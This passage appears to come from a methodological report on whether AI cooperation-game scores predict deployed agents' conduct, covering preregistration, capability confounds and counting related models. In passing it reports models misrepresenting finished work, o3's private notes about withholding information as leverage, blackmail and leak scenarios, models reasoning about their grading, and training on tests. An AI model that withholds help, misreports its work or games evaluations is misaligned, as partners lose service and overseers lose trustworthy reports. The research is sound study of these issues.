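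The measuring tools change too. In April 2026, OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and acknowledged that they were sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. Researchers who forecast from cooperation scores should keep a working copy of the games, the opponents and the AI judge so they can still check the forecasts after improving their methods.

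For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed the same kind of traffic with both Sol and GPT-5.5, and forecast that Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. Comparing two simulations removes errors that affect both models equally, so the predicted difference can be accurate even when the predicted rates are off.

Comparisons with older models have a similar problem. The GPT-5.4 card lists scores for the latest versions of earlier models, which may differ from the versions at launch. These scores are useful for choosing a model today, but a researcher who compared them with last year's outcomes could be matching one version's scores with another version's behavior.

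Users also change what they ask for, especially when a model can do more than the last one. Forecasts based on recent conversations are therefore more accurate, and OpenAI's forecasts were less accurate when it replayed public chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent conversations. An agent's partners can also adapt to it. If suppliers learn that a purchasing agent never complains about late deliveries, they may deliver late more often, and the agent's results will get worse although the agent hasn't changed. Researchers can allow for some of this by recording the partner in each deal and making separate forecasts for different kinds of partner.

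### When developers train on the test

If buyers care about a cooperation score, developers have a reason to raise it. Suppose the developer of agent B, one of the six invented purchasing agents, trains its model on the Prisoner's Dilemma. B's score rises from 30% to 95%, but it treats suppliers as before and still keeps 70% of its agreements. The forecast for B from the line fitted to the six agents would rise from 77% to 94%. Evidence gathered before developers had a reason to raise the score may therefore be a poor guide to how well the score works afterwards.

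Developers already deal with this in other tests. The GPT-5.4 card notes that its tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions try to hijack a model, came from the same data as the training material. Those tests can't show how the model would handle new attacks. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of hacking ability, OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the material and built a new version from 20 recently disclosed software flaws. OpenAI wrote some of Astra's alignment tests only after training had ended, including one that checks whether a model respects a refusal from an automatic safety reviewer. OpenAI also suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its grading much like tests it saw during training.

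Cooperation researchers could keep some games secret and write new ones for each generation of models. If a model cooperated much more in the published games than in similar new ones, that would suggest training on the published games, just as a similar gap can suggest recall of famous games. But secret and new games can't show whether training has made the score misleading. A developer might train a model to cooperate in thousands of varied situations. The training would have succeeded if the model then treated its partners better in deployment, but the model might only have learned to play games well. Only outcomes from deployment could distinguish these two cases.

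### What to write down beforehand

OpenAI's registration fixed the categories, the measurement period, the hypotheses, the scoring rule and the statistical tests. A cooperation study must also fix how it turns game moves into a score and how it deals with partners who affect the outcome.

| Part of the study | What to fix | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Model version, instructions, tools and settings, and what to do if any of them changes | An agent can change while keeping its name |
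| Games | Opponents, wordings, number of repetitions, handling of unreadable replies and the formula for the score | Each offers a way to tune the score |
| Outcome | One main outcome, which deals count and the judge's exact instructions | With several outcomes, one may fit by luck |
| Period and partners | Start and end dates, the marketplace, the minimum number of deals and the handling of agents that drop out | Behaviour varies over time and between partners |
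| Forecasts | A number for each agent, with a range | A prediction that cooperative agents will "do better" leaves too much room for interpretation |
| Baselines | The simple forecasts to beat, with their data and code | Both of the mistakes that OpenAI corrected were in its baselines |
| Scoring | The measure of error, the test, the treatment of related models and the result that would count as failure | A few common behaviours can decide the verdict |
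| Access | Who can see the outcomes, and from what date | Outsiders need some reason to believe that the study was blind |

Some plans will need changes, for instance because a developer withdraws a model halfway through. The researchers should register each change with its date and reason, then score both the original and the revised forecasts. A firm that doesn't want competitors to see its forecasts can leave a sealed copy with a third party. That party should disclose how many forecasts it holds, because otherwise the firm could deposit ten and reveal only the most accurate one.

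## Does a cooperation score add anything to capability scores?

A registered forecast can come true for reasons that have little to do with cooperation. If more capable models both score higher in the games and keep more agreements, a buyer could learn as much from capability benchmarks, which developers publish anyway. The games are worth running only if they improve a forecast that already uses capability scores.

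A model that follows a long game well may also make fewer mistakes with invoices, which would raise both its game score and its record at work. But capability can also reduce cooperation, as with the newer models that defected in *CoopEval*'s one-shot games. A more capable purchasing agent might notice that a contract lets it cancel for free. Researchers have to measure which effect is larger because it is hard to guess.

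### Which way capability pushes

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to check whether safety tests add anything to capability scores. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many safety results rose so closely with capability that a developer could present a bigger model as progress on safety, which the researchers called safetywashing. More capable models did better on tests of ethical knowledge but worse on some tests of behaviour.

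Those models are now old, and later studies have found both positive and negative correlations. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined agents are to use dangerous capabilities, found almost no correlation. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models did better.

| Behaviour | Study | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical | Ren and colleagues | 0.82 |
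| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | Ren and colleagues | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | Ren and colleagues | −0.67 |
| Not using dangerous capabilities | *PropensityBench* | 0.10 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, 21 models | *Safety, or Just Capability?* | −0.44 |
| The same, 40 models | *Safety, or Just Capability?* | −0.16 |

*LPS-Bench* (2026) found that agents that followed instructions better also acted more safely on long computer tasks, excluding failed runs. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average safety score was 0.09 lower.

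Even two parts of one test can correlate differently with capability. Ren and colleagues split a bias test into questions that give enough information to answer and questions that don't. Scores on the first kind had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, and scores on the second had a correlation of −0.37. Cooperation researchers therefore have to measure the correlation for their own games and models rather than rely on a figure from another study.

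### Helping when it costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* examines this relationship for cooperation itself. Ten copies of a model work together as agents for 20 rounds. Each agent holds some of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each needing four pieces. Agents can ask one another for missing pieces. There is no penalty for sending a piece, and the sender keeps its copy. Every agent is prompted to maximise the group's total revenue.

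A simple program that always asks, answers and submits on time completes about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini completed 50% of that number, while the more capable o3 completed 17%. Across eight models, the correlation between capability and performance was 0.16, and the paper concludes that capability doesn't predict cooperation. With so few models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. Such results can be unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models became 0.02 across 18.

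Performance in this experiment also depends on willingness and skill. To separate them, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In the "cooperation" column below, software made all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer. In the "competence" column, software answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work. All figures are percentages of the simple program's output.

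| Model | Normal run | Cooperation | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

The paper attributes the low cooperation figures of o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini to agents withholding or delaying information. This is plausible for o3, since about 39% of its private notes discussed withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. It is less convincing for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in normal runs. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests automatically. Perhaps it couldn't handle so many requests, in which case the "cooperation" column also partly measures competence.

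### Calculating what the game adds

Three correlations are enough to calculate how much a game adds to a capability score. Let r_YC be the correlation between capability and the outcome, r_YG the correlation between the game and the outcome, and r_CG the correlation between capability and the game. The share of the variation in the outcome that the two scores account for together is

R² = (r_YC² + r_YG² − 2 × r_YC × r_YG × r_CG) / (1 − r_CG²).

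Capability alone accounts for r_YC². Subtracting this leaves the game's contribution:

increment = (r_YG − r_YC × r_CG)² / (1 − r_CG²).

If capability explained the whole connection between the game and the outcome, their correlation would be r_YC × r_CG. The game adds something only to the extent that its actual correlation with the outcome differs from this product.

Suppose capability scores correlate 0.5 with the share of agreements kept, game scores correlate 0.4 with it, and the two scores correlate 0.6 with each other. Capability alone accounts for 25% of the variation in agreements kept. Both scores together account for (0.25 + 0.16 − 0.24)/0.64 = 26.6%, so the game adds about 1.6 percentage points and shrinks the typical forecast error by about 1%. The game alone would account for 16%, which might look impressive to someone who hadn't checked capability. It would add the full 16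 points if its scores were uncorrelated with capability, and nothing if the correlation were 0.8.

For comparison, the same formula can be applied to the eight models in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. The competence score accounts for 30% of the variation in normal performance, and adding the cooperation score raises this to 83%. Adding random numbers instead would raise it by about 12 points on average, so a 53-point increase is large even for eight models. But both scores come from the same task as the outcome, which makes prediction much easier than predicting a supplier's invoices from a Prisoner's Dilemma score.

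### How a noisy capability score misleads

Even a real improvement in R² doesn't show that cooperativeness matters. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths to show why. Both rise on hot days, so they correlate at 0.49 although neither causes the other. Adjusting for recorded temperature removes the correlation. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, leaves a correlation of 0.33. Across 10,000 simulations, the correlation left after adjusting for the ratings was statistically significant 92% of the time.

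A capability benchmark can be like those heat ratings. Suppose that true capability correlates 0.6 with agreements kept and 0.667 with the game score, and that the game has no other connection to the outcome. The game will still correlate 0.6 × 0.667 = 0.4 with agreements kept. If the researcher could measure capability perfectly, the game would add exactly nothing. But suppose the capability score has a reliability of 0.7. Its correlations shrink by a factor of √0.7, to 0.50 with the outcome and 0.56 with the game. The increment is then

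(0.4 − 0.50 × 0.56)² / (1 − 0.56²) = 0.02.

This false increment is slightly larger than the one in the first example, and the two sets of correlations look almost the same. A researcher who saw only the scores and outcomes couldn't tell from the increment whether cooperativeness had any effect.

More data makes this problem worse. With 25 unrelated models, the false increment would be statistically significant about 12% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. With 500, it would be significant about 96% of the time, because a larger sample makes the leftover effect of capability easier to detect.

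Reliability here means how well a benchmark measures capability in general, so 0.7 is plausible even though rerunning a benchmark on the same model usually gives nearly the same score. Different benchmarks often rank models differently. The capability benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. If they all measured a single underlying capability equally well, each one's reliability as a measure of it would be 0.675.

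### Treating capability as a latent variable

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend modelling capability as a **latent variable**, meaning a quantity that nobody observes directly but that several scores reflect with some error. In a simple version, with T for true capability, G for the game score and Y for the outcome,

benchmark_j = λ_j × T + error_j

Y = β × T + γ × G + error.

λ_j measures how strongly benchmark j reflects capability, and β is capability's own effect on the outcome. The researcher estimates both equations together, allowing T and G to be correlated, and tests whether γ differs from zero. Because the first equation accounts for the benchmarks' measurement errors, γ doesn't include the effect of capability that the benchmarks failed to measure.

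With only one benchmark, a researcher can't estimate its error this way but can try a range of assumed reliabilities. In the first example, the game's effect disappears if the capability score has a reliability of 0.5 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.75. More cooperative agents keep more agreements than less cooperative agents of equal capability if the reliability is higher than that, and fewer if it is lower. To claim that the game adds something, a researcher would therefore have to show that the benchmark's reliability is above 0.75.

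The method needs a lot of data. In one set of Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations, detecting a moderate direct effect (a partial correlation of 0.3) took about 80 cases when the control was measured perfectly, 180 when its reliability was 0.8, and 1,200 when it was 0.4. Researchers don't have 1,200 unrelated AI models, so it makes sense to improve the capability measure first. Averaging 12 benchmarks with a reliability of 0.675 each gives a score with a reliability of 0.96, which would cut the false increment in the second example to less than 0.001.

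Averaging benchmark scores helps only if the benchmarks cover the capability that matters. A dozen tests of general knowledge won't show whether an agent can use a payment system over many steps. Kumar and colleagues' study of report-writing teams also didn't control for this skill.

A latent variable can also reflect something other than capability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed open models' results on 19 reasoning tasks. In a standard latent-variable model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common and was closely related to model size. Kearns therefore proposed a statistical model that includes size and allows for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of the scale, which reduced the largest factor's share to 41%. But the share fell just as far when Kearns allowed for the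 levelling off without including size, so including size doesn't seem to have caused the drop. The full model also predicted scores on held-out tasks somewhat better than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the second example, the game slightly improves the forecast by serving as an extra, indirect capability test. A buyer who cares only about accurate forecasts might not mind why it helps, but a second capability benchmark as good as the first would add about 0.044, roughly twice as much as the game.

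### Suppression and over-control

A researcher can also make the opposite mistake of discarding a useful game because its score doesn't correlate with the outcome. Suppose capable agents make fewer clerical errors, so that capability correlates 0.5 with agreements kept, but they also defect more in games, so that capability correlates −0.4 with the game score. The game score could then have no correlation with agreements kept, because the more cooperative agents also tend to make more errors. Adding it to the capability score would still raise R² by 0.04/0.84 = 0.048, because among equally capable agents, the more cooperative ones keep more agreements.

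Statisticians call this suppression because one influence hides the other. Suppression can easily appear by chance in a small sample, so a researcher who expects it should preregister the predicted sign of the game's effect.

Over-control means adjusting for something that is part of how cooperation works. For example, training that makes a model attentive to other people's requests might raise its score on an instruction-following benchmark and also help it keep agreements. If a researcher compares only models with equal instruction-following scores, the comparison leaves out some of the benefit of being cooperative.

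The choice of capability score matters for the same reason. Both *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* and PropensityBench measured capability using ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Ren and colleagues classed those ratings as a measure of alignment and found a correlation of 0.62 with their own capability score. People may prefer a model partly because it is considerate, so adjusting for these ratings could remove some of the disposition being studied.

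Whether over-control is a problem depends on the question. A buyer who already has the instruction-following score should control for it, because they want to know what the game adds to the information they have. A researcher who wants to know whether cooperativeness affects conduct should not control for abilities that cooperativeness might improve, or should report the results with and without those controls.

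### Tests of the increment so far

*Safetywashing* measured only how closely safety scores correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues noted that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a score that is mostly noise would also have one. To find out whether a score is useful, researchers also need an outcome for it to predict.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* included such outcomes. Its capability score, which combined two tests of academic knowledge, correlated 0.60 with success on simulated retail tasks. After adjusting for that score, the researchers found no significant relationship between task success and any of three safety benchmarks. But with about 20 models, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so the benchmarks might still add useful information to the capability score.

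Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested dispositions more directly. For each of 12 models, they trained a program to predict which questions the model would answer correctly, based on the abilities each question required. They then added the dispositions each question called for, such as caution about answering beyond one's knowledge. This raised the program's AUC by an average of 0.019 on benchmarks it had not seen, with improvements for 10 of the 12 models, but by only 0.0015 on new questions from benchmarks it had seen.

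This is some of the best evidence that disposition scores can improve predictions based on capability scores, but the gain is small and none of the dispositions was cooperativeness. The predictions were also about whether questions would be answered correctly, for which ability should matter most. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect dispositions to matter more when agents work on long tasks or with others, but they haven't tested this.

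Different cooperation games may not measure the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models' rankings on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. One widely reported bias score agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Sometimes benchmarks with the same format agreed more than benchmarks with the same subject. Researchers could run the same check on cooperation games. If multiple-choice games ranked models more like multiple-choice exams than like free-form negotiations, the shared format would be a likely explanation.

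### Other predictors to beat

A buyer usually knows more about an agent than its benchmark results. Some of this information is free, so a cooperation score should also be compared with that free information.

| Rival predictor | Why it might work | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Models from one developer share training methods | In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the developer accounted for 34% and 57% of the variation in two safety outcomes after adjusting for capability |
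| Model size | Larger models usually perform better | In Kearns's data, size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task |
| Instructions | They tell the agent what to aim for | Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted models' measured dispositions with prompts, and in 37 of 48 cases the result correlated at least 0.9 with the intended strength |
| Previous version's record | Updates often leave most behaviour unchanged | OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.4 was hardly more accurate than GPT-5.2's old rates |

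As with Affonso's results, chance probably accounts for part of the developer figures. Size is also hard to use for the models most firms buy, because developers rarely publish it.

Game scores can appear to predict behavior well only because they differ between developers. Suppose developer X's two models score 60% and 70% in the games and keep 90% and 88% of their agreements in deployment. Developer Y's two models score 20% and 30% and keep 80% and 78%. Across the four models, the correlation between game score and agreements kept is 0.90. But a buyer who has already chosen developer X and picks its higher-scoring model gets the less reliable one. Researchers should also report how well the score predicts differences between models from the same developer.

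Researchers can make a simple forecast of a new model's behavior from the previous version's record, adjust it for the change in capability, and measure how much adding the game score reduces its errors. This is more practical than putting every rival predictor into one equation. With 25 models from seven developers, separate terms for each developer would use up much of the data. Adjusting for the developer could also remove part of the effect being tested, because a developer's training method may be what makes its models cooperative.

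The buyer can change an agent's instructions, and sometimes its incentives, unlike the other rival predictors. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, an explicit three-step procedure for asking, sending and submitting roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Paying agents a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information they shared raised o3's performance from 17% to about 49% of the optimum, almost level with o3-mini's in its normal runs. A firm whose agent cooperates too little may therefore gain more by changing the agent's instructions or incentives than by using game scores to choose another model.

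## How many models are needed when many are related?

Affonso's games produced 826,990 decisions, but only 25 models made them. A buyer choosing between models by their cooperation scores needs to know whether higher-scoring models also behave better in deployment. The 25 models provide at most 25 independent data points for testing this, and fewer if some of them are near-copies of others.

### More rounds are not more models

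Extra rounds make a model's score more precise. If a model cooperates 40% of the time, 100 independent rounds give its rate to within about 10 percentage points, and 10,000 rounds to within about 1. But even a perfectly precise score for one model isn't enough to predict whether another model with the same score would keep as many agreements.

Ecologists use the term pseudoreplication for treating repeated measurements of one case as separate cases. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research with language models, gives the example of a researcher who analyses 1,000 replies from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants. This makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Having the model play 1,000 different characters doesn't solve the problem. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues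 that such characters aren't independent of one another, so they support conclusions only about the model that plays them.

Even a slight resemblance between results from the same source can matter a lot. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe an analysis by Moulton of the earnings of 18,946 people in 49 US states. The predictors were features of the state, so everyone in a state had the same values. The errors (the part of earnings that the equation didn't explain) correlated at only 0.032 between people in the same state, yet the correct standard errors were 3.7 times as large as the usual formula suggested. The approximate rule is

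variance inflation = 1 + (similarity of predictor) × (similarity of errors) × (results per group − 1).

A model's game score is the same for all of its results, just as a feature of a state is the same for everyone in that state. Kumar and colleagues' study of report-writing teams averaged about 85 results per model. If the errors for one model's results had a correlation of just 0.05, the variance would be inflated by a factor of 1 + 1 × 0.05 × 84 = 5.2, and the intervals should be about 2.3 times as wide. They should be wider still because some models had far more results than others.

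### How many unrelated models are enough?

The standard confidence interval for a correlation, which the statistician Ronald Fisher devised, depends only on the correlation r and the number of cases n. It takes three steps:

1. Convert the correlation to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].
2. Add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3).
3. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1).

The correlation across the eight models in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* is 0.16, which gives a Fisher z of 0.161. The margin is 1.96/√5 = 0.877, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.715 to 1.038 for z and from −0.61 to 0.78 for r. More games per model would not reduce this margin, which depends only on the number of models. With 80 unrelated models and the same correlation, the interval for r would run from −0.06 to 0.37.

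To plan a study, researchers usually ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the true correlation has a given size. The number of models they need is approximately

n = (2.80/z)² + 3,

where z is now the converted value of the true correlation, and 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance test and 0.84 for the 80% power.

| True correlation | Unrelated models needed | Chance of detecting it with 25 models |
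|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 31% |
| 0.14 | about 400 | 10% |

With 25 models, only correlations of about 0.40 or more are statistically significant. A study of that size would probably miss a correlation of 0.3, which would make a cooperation score about as good as cognitive ability tests in hiring, by the revised estimates. It would also probably miss a correlation of 0.14, the average that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found for games played by people. If the true correlation were either of these and the study did find a significant one, its estimate would be too high, and nearly three times too high or more if the true value were 0.14.

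### How models come to be related

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) mentions one leaderboard with more than 2,000 models. But many models have a common origin, which can create spurious correlations. *Neighbours and relatives*, an article about comparing cultures, points out that countries with more IKEA stores also have more Nobel prizes. Northern Europe has many of both, so a researcher who counts each northern country separately turns one regional pattern into several data points. Similarly, if a developer's four models all cooperate in games and all keep their agreements, a researcher who counts each model separately may be counting one training method four times.

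The most closely related models share **weights**, the numbers a model learns in training. Five pairs among Kumar and colleagues' 41 models appear to do this. In other cases, a developer starts from an existing model and trains it further. Kim and colleagues compared two of Meta's Llama models, one of which also handles images and seems to be based on a text-only relative. When both models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

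Developers don't always disclose such links. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares models' weights instead of their answers, and concludes that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, is not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. A researcher who relied on developers' names would have counted each pair as two unrelated models.

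Models can also become alike without sharing weights. In **distillation**, a developer trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models by their internal representations of words, found that distillation had moved a Llama-based student measurably closer to a teacher whose weights it didn't share. Shared training data and methods may have a similar effect. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random guessing. This agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies.

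### Relatives and strangers

Most of this evidence concerns errors on test questions, and the findings are mixed on how much families matter. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The models' results correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge other models' answers. They had predicted that judges from the same family would share more errors. The difference was 0.19 in the expected direction on one dataset and 0.08 in the opposite direction on another. Among the strongest commercial models, judges from different companies were about as alike (0.42) as three versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family effect among 15 small models, though they all tended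 to err on the same questions.

Shared errors greatly reduce the value of asking several models the same question. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated that nine judges from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that adding more judges like them could never raise this above 2.6. This limits the value of using a panel of AI judges to label deployment logs, but it doesn't mean that a validation study has only two or three models' worth of evidence. If all models tend to cooperate on the same occasions, their scores rise or fall together, which doesn't affect how they compare.

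The number of models a validation study needs depends on how much more alike models from the same family are than models from different families. A rough estimate from *Hidden Clones* is (0.67 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53) = 0.30, meaning that family accounts for about 30% of the differences between models' results.

For cooperation itself, Affonso's published rates imply a similarity of about 0.2 between models from the same developer, but with only seven developers, the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 0.7. Similarity also varies widely around this average. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, so on this measure they are practically one model. Its two smaller models cooperated about 40% of the time, and OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%.

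### The effective number of models

The same rule that inflates the variance gives the number of unrelated models that would be as informative as the related ones:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family and ρ is the similarity within families. The effective number of models is n if ρ is 0 and the number of families if ρ is 1. Kumar and colleagues' 41 models come from 12 families, so m averages 3.4. With ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 41/(1 + 2.4 × 0.5), or about 19.

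This is too optimistic because the families range in size from one model to ten. Cameron and Miller give a correction for unequal groups, which replaces m with the family size averaged over models rather than over families. Ten models belong to a family of ten, six to a family of six, and so on, so the average is 5.1.

| ρ | Effective n, equal families | Effective n, actual families |
|---|---|---|
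| 0.1 | 33 | 29 |
| 0.25 | 26 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 13 |
| 1 | 12 | 8 |

For a correlation between game scores and outcomes, ρ is the similarity of related models' game scores multiplied by their similarity in the part of their conduct that the scores don't explain. A ρ of 0.5 would require similarities of about 0.7 each. If Affonso's 0.2 is typical for the games and the similarity in conduct is 0.5, ρ is 0.1, and the 41 models provide as much information as about 29 unrelated ones. Nobody has measured how similar related models are in deployment, so a researcher should report the result for several values of ρ.

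The value chosen can change the conclusion. Suppose the 41 models show a correlation of 0.35 between game scores and agreements kept. If the models were unrelated, the 95% interval would run from 0.05 to 0.59. With an effective number of 13, it would run from about −0.25 to 0.76. With that effective number, an ordinary test at the 5% level would also find a score unrelated to agreements kept significant about a quarter of the time.

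Relatedness raises the number of models needed by the same factor that it reduces the effective sample size. To detect a true correlation of 0.3 with equal-sized families of 3.4 models and a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.5, a researcher would need about 190 models from 55 families. Adding a model from a new family helps much more than adding another from a family already in the sample, such as Qwen.

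### Random effects for model and family

The effective number is useful for planning, but once researchers have data, they can allow for families directly. The most common way is to add a term for each model and each family to the prediction equation:

y = α + β × G + family + model + error.

Here y is one result and G is the model's game score. Results from the same family share a family term, and results from the same model also share a model term. The researcher assumes that each kind of term comes from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. If families differ a lot for reasons unrelated to the game, the interval around β widens.

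With few families, the estimate of the spread between them is poor. Kumar and colleagues estimated this spread at 0.084 for play in the games, with a 95% interval from 0.030 to 0.163, a more than fivefold range.

A single β also combines the relationship between families with the relationship within them, and these can have opposite signs, as they did for the invented developers X and Y. Linguists face the same problem because languages also belong to families. *Computational Typology* (2025) found that a statistical model with family terms fitted its data far better than one that treated languages as independent. It showed that two grammatical features were associated across families but couldn't determine whether they were also associated within families. AI researchers can separate the two relationships by using each family's average game score and each model's difference from that average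 as two predictors.

### Leaving out one family at a time

A simpler check is to repeat the analysis without each family in turn. If β₍g₎ is the estimate without family g, and G now stands for the number of families, the results also give a standard error:

SE = √[(G − 1)/G × Σ(β₍g₎ − β)²].

Suppose β is 0.40 across six families, and leaving out each family in turn gives estimates of 0.42, 0.38, 0.41, 0.44, 0.39 and 0.10. The standard error is 0.28. With six families, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either side of 0.40, from −0.31 to 1.11. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the last family. Without it, the game score predicts very little. If the last estimate had been 0.37, the interval would have been 0.26 to 0.54.

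*When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2026) reports that this method is usually more reliable than the standard correction for grouped data. No method works well if one group is very large. MacKinnon's example has 19 groups of 500 observations and one of 10,000. A sample in which 15 of 41 models come from Alibaba has a similar problem.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a group. Kumar and colleagues list Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as three families, although Alibaba developed all of them. If the three share training methods, treating them as separate makes the interval too narrow. Grouping by developer avoids this but leaves nine groups instead of twelve, which makes the standard error less reliable. MacKinnon suggests running several methods and trusting a result more when they agree. For AI models, a result that is significant when models are grouped by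 family but not when they are grouped by developer deserves little trust.

### Borrowing family trees from biology

Family labels treat all members of a family as equally related. Biologists comparing species use a tree instead, and **phylogenetic regression** takes the distances on the tree into account:

β = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y.

X contains the game scores and a column of ones for the constant, y contains the outcomes, and C contains the similarity expected between each pair of models from their shared history. If two models share 80% of their history, their errors are expected to correlate at 0.8, and the average of the pair gives only about as much information as 1.1 unrelated models. The difference between them is still quite informative, because their shared training can't explain why one sibling would score much higher in the games and also keep more agreements.

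Researchers can often reconstruct the tree from text the models write, which helps with commercial models, whose weights are secret. *PhyloLM* (2024) recovered the known relationships among five Mistral models, except for the position of the root. *LLM DNA* (2025) generally recovered the order in which model generations appeared, such as Llama 2 before Llama 3, without using release dates. The text used to build the tree should be unrelated to cooperation, or the correction could remove part of the effect the researcher is looking for.

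Any such tree is uncertain. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021), a study of the sound systems of related languages, repeated its analysis on 1,000 likely family trees to account for this. AI researchers could do the same, but two problems would remain. A tree gives each model one parent, while a distilled model may get its weights from one model and much of its behaviour from another. The usual version of the method also assumes that traits drift gradually, but the steep fall in cooperation among OpenAI's small models looks more like the result of deliberate changes in training. Phylogenetic regression is worth trying as a check, but its results shouldn't carry more weight than those of the simpler methods.

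### Shuffling scores within families

A permutation test needs fewer assumptions. The researcher shuffles the game scores among models of the same family, recalculates the link between scores and outcomes, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real scores fit the outcomes better than 95% of the shuffled ones, the games probably predict differences within families. Shuffling scores across all models would be a mistake, because it would break up the families and make similarity among related models look like successful prediction.

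This test can't use families with only one model, and it ignores differences between families. Two families of two models allow only four arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.25. Getting a p-value below 0.05 takes at least five such families, which allow 32 arrangements.

*TokenPrint* shuffles the family labels among the models to test whether related models are more alike, and found that they were on its measure. A researcher could run the same test on cooperation scores before choosing a correction, but with few models, the test could easily miss a family effect.

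### Making more agents from the same models

Researchers who can't find more models can still make more agents, for example 250 by giving each of 25 models ten different sets of instructions. With ρ = 0.5 between agents on the same model, the formula gives an effective number of about 45, but the researchers still have only 25 models. Suppose one set of instructions tells agents to get the lowest price by any means, and every model then defects more in games and breaks more agreements. Game scores will predict conduct across the 250 agents, even if differences in game scores between models don't predict differences in their conduct.

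Each way of making extra agents therefore answers its own question.

| What the researcher varies | What the extra agents can show |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Whether instructions that raise the game score also improve conduct |
| Tools, memory and approval software | Whether the score still predicts conduct when the software around the model changes |
| Further training of one model | Whether changing a model's disposition changes its conduct |

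Varying the instructions takes little effort and directly helps a developer who has already chosen a model. Varying the software helps firms that want to know whether they must repeat the games after each change to an agent. In both cases, the researcher should compare agents that share a model, then check whether the pattern is the same across models.

Further training, or fine-tuning, comes closest to producing new models, but the copies usually remain similar to the original. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) found that the later in training two copies separate, the less they differ. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different random starting points. The two judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge raised the panel's effective number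 of judges by only 0.11.

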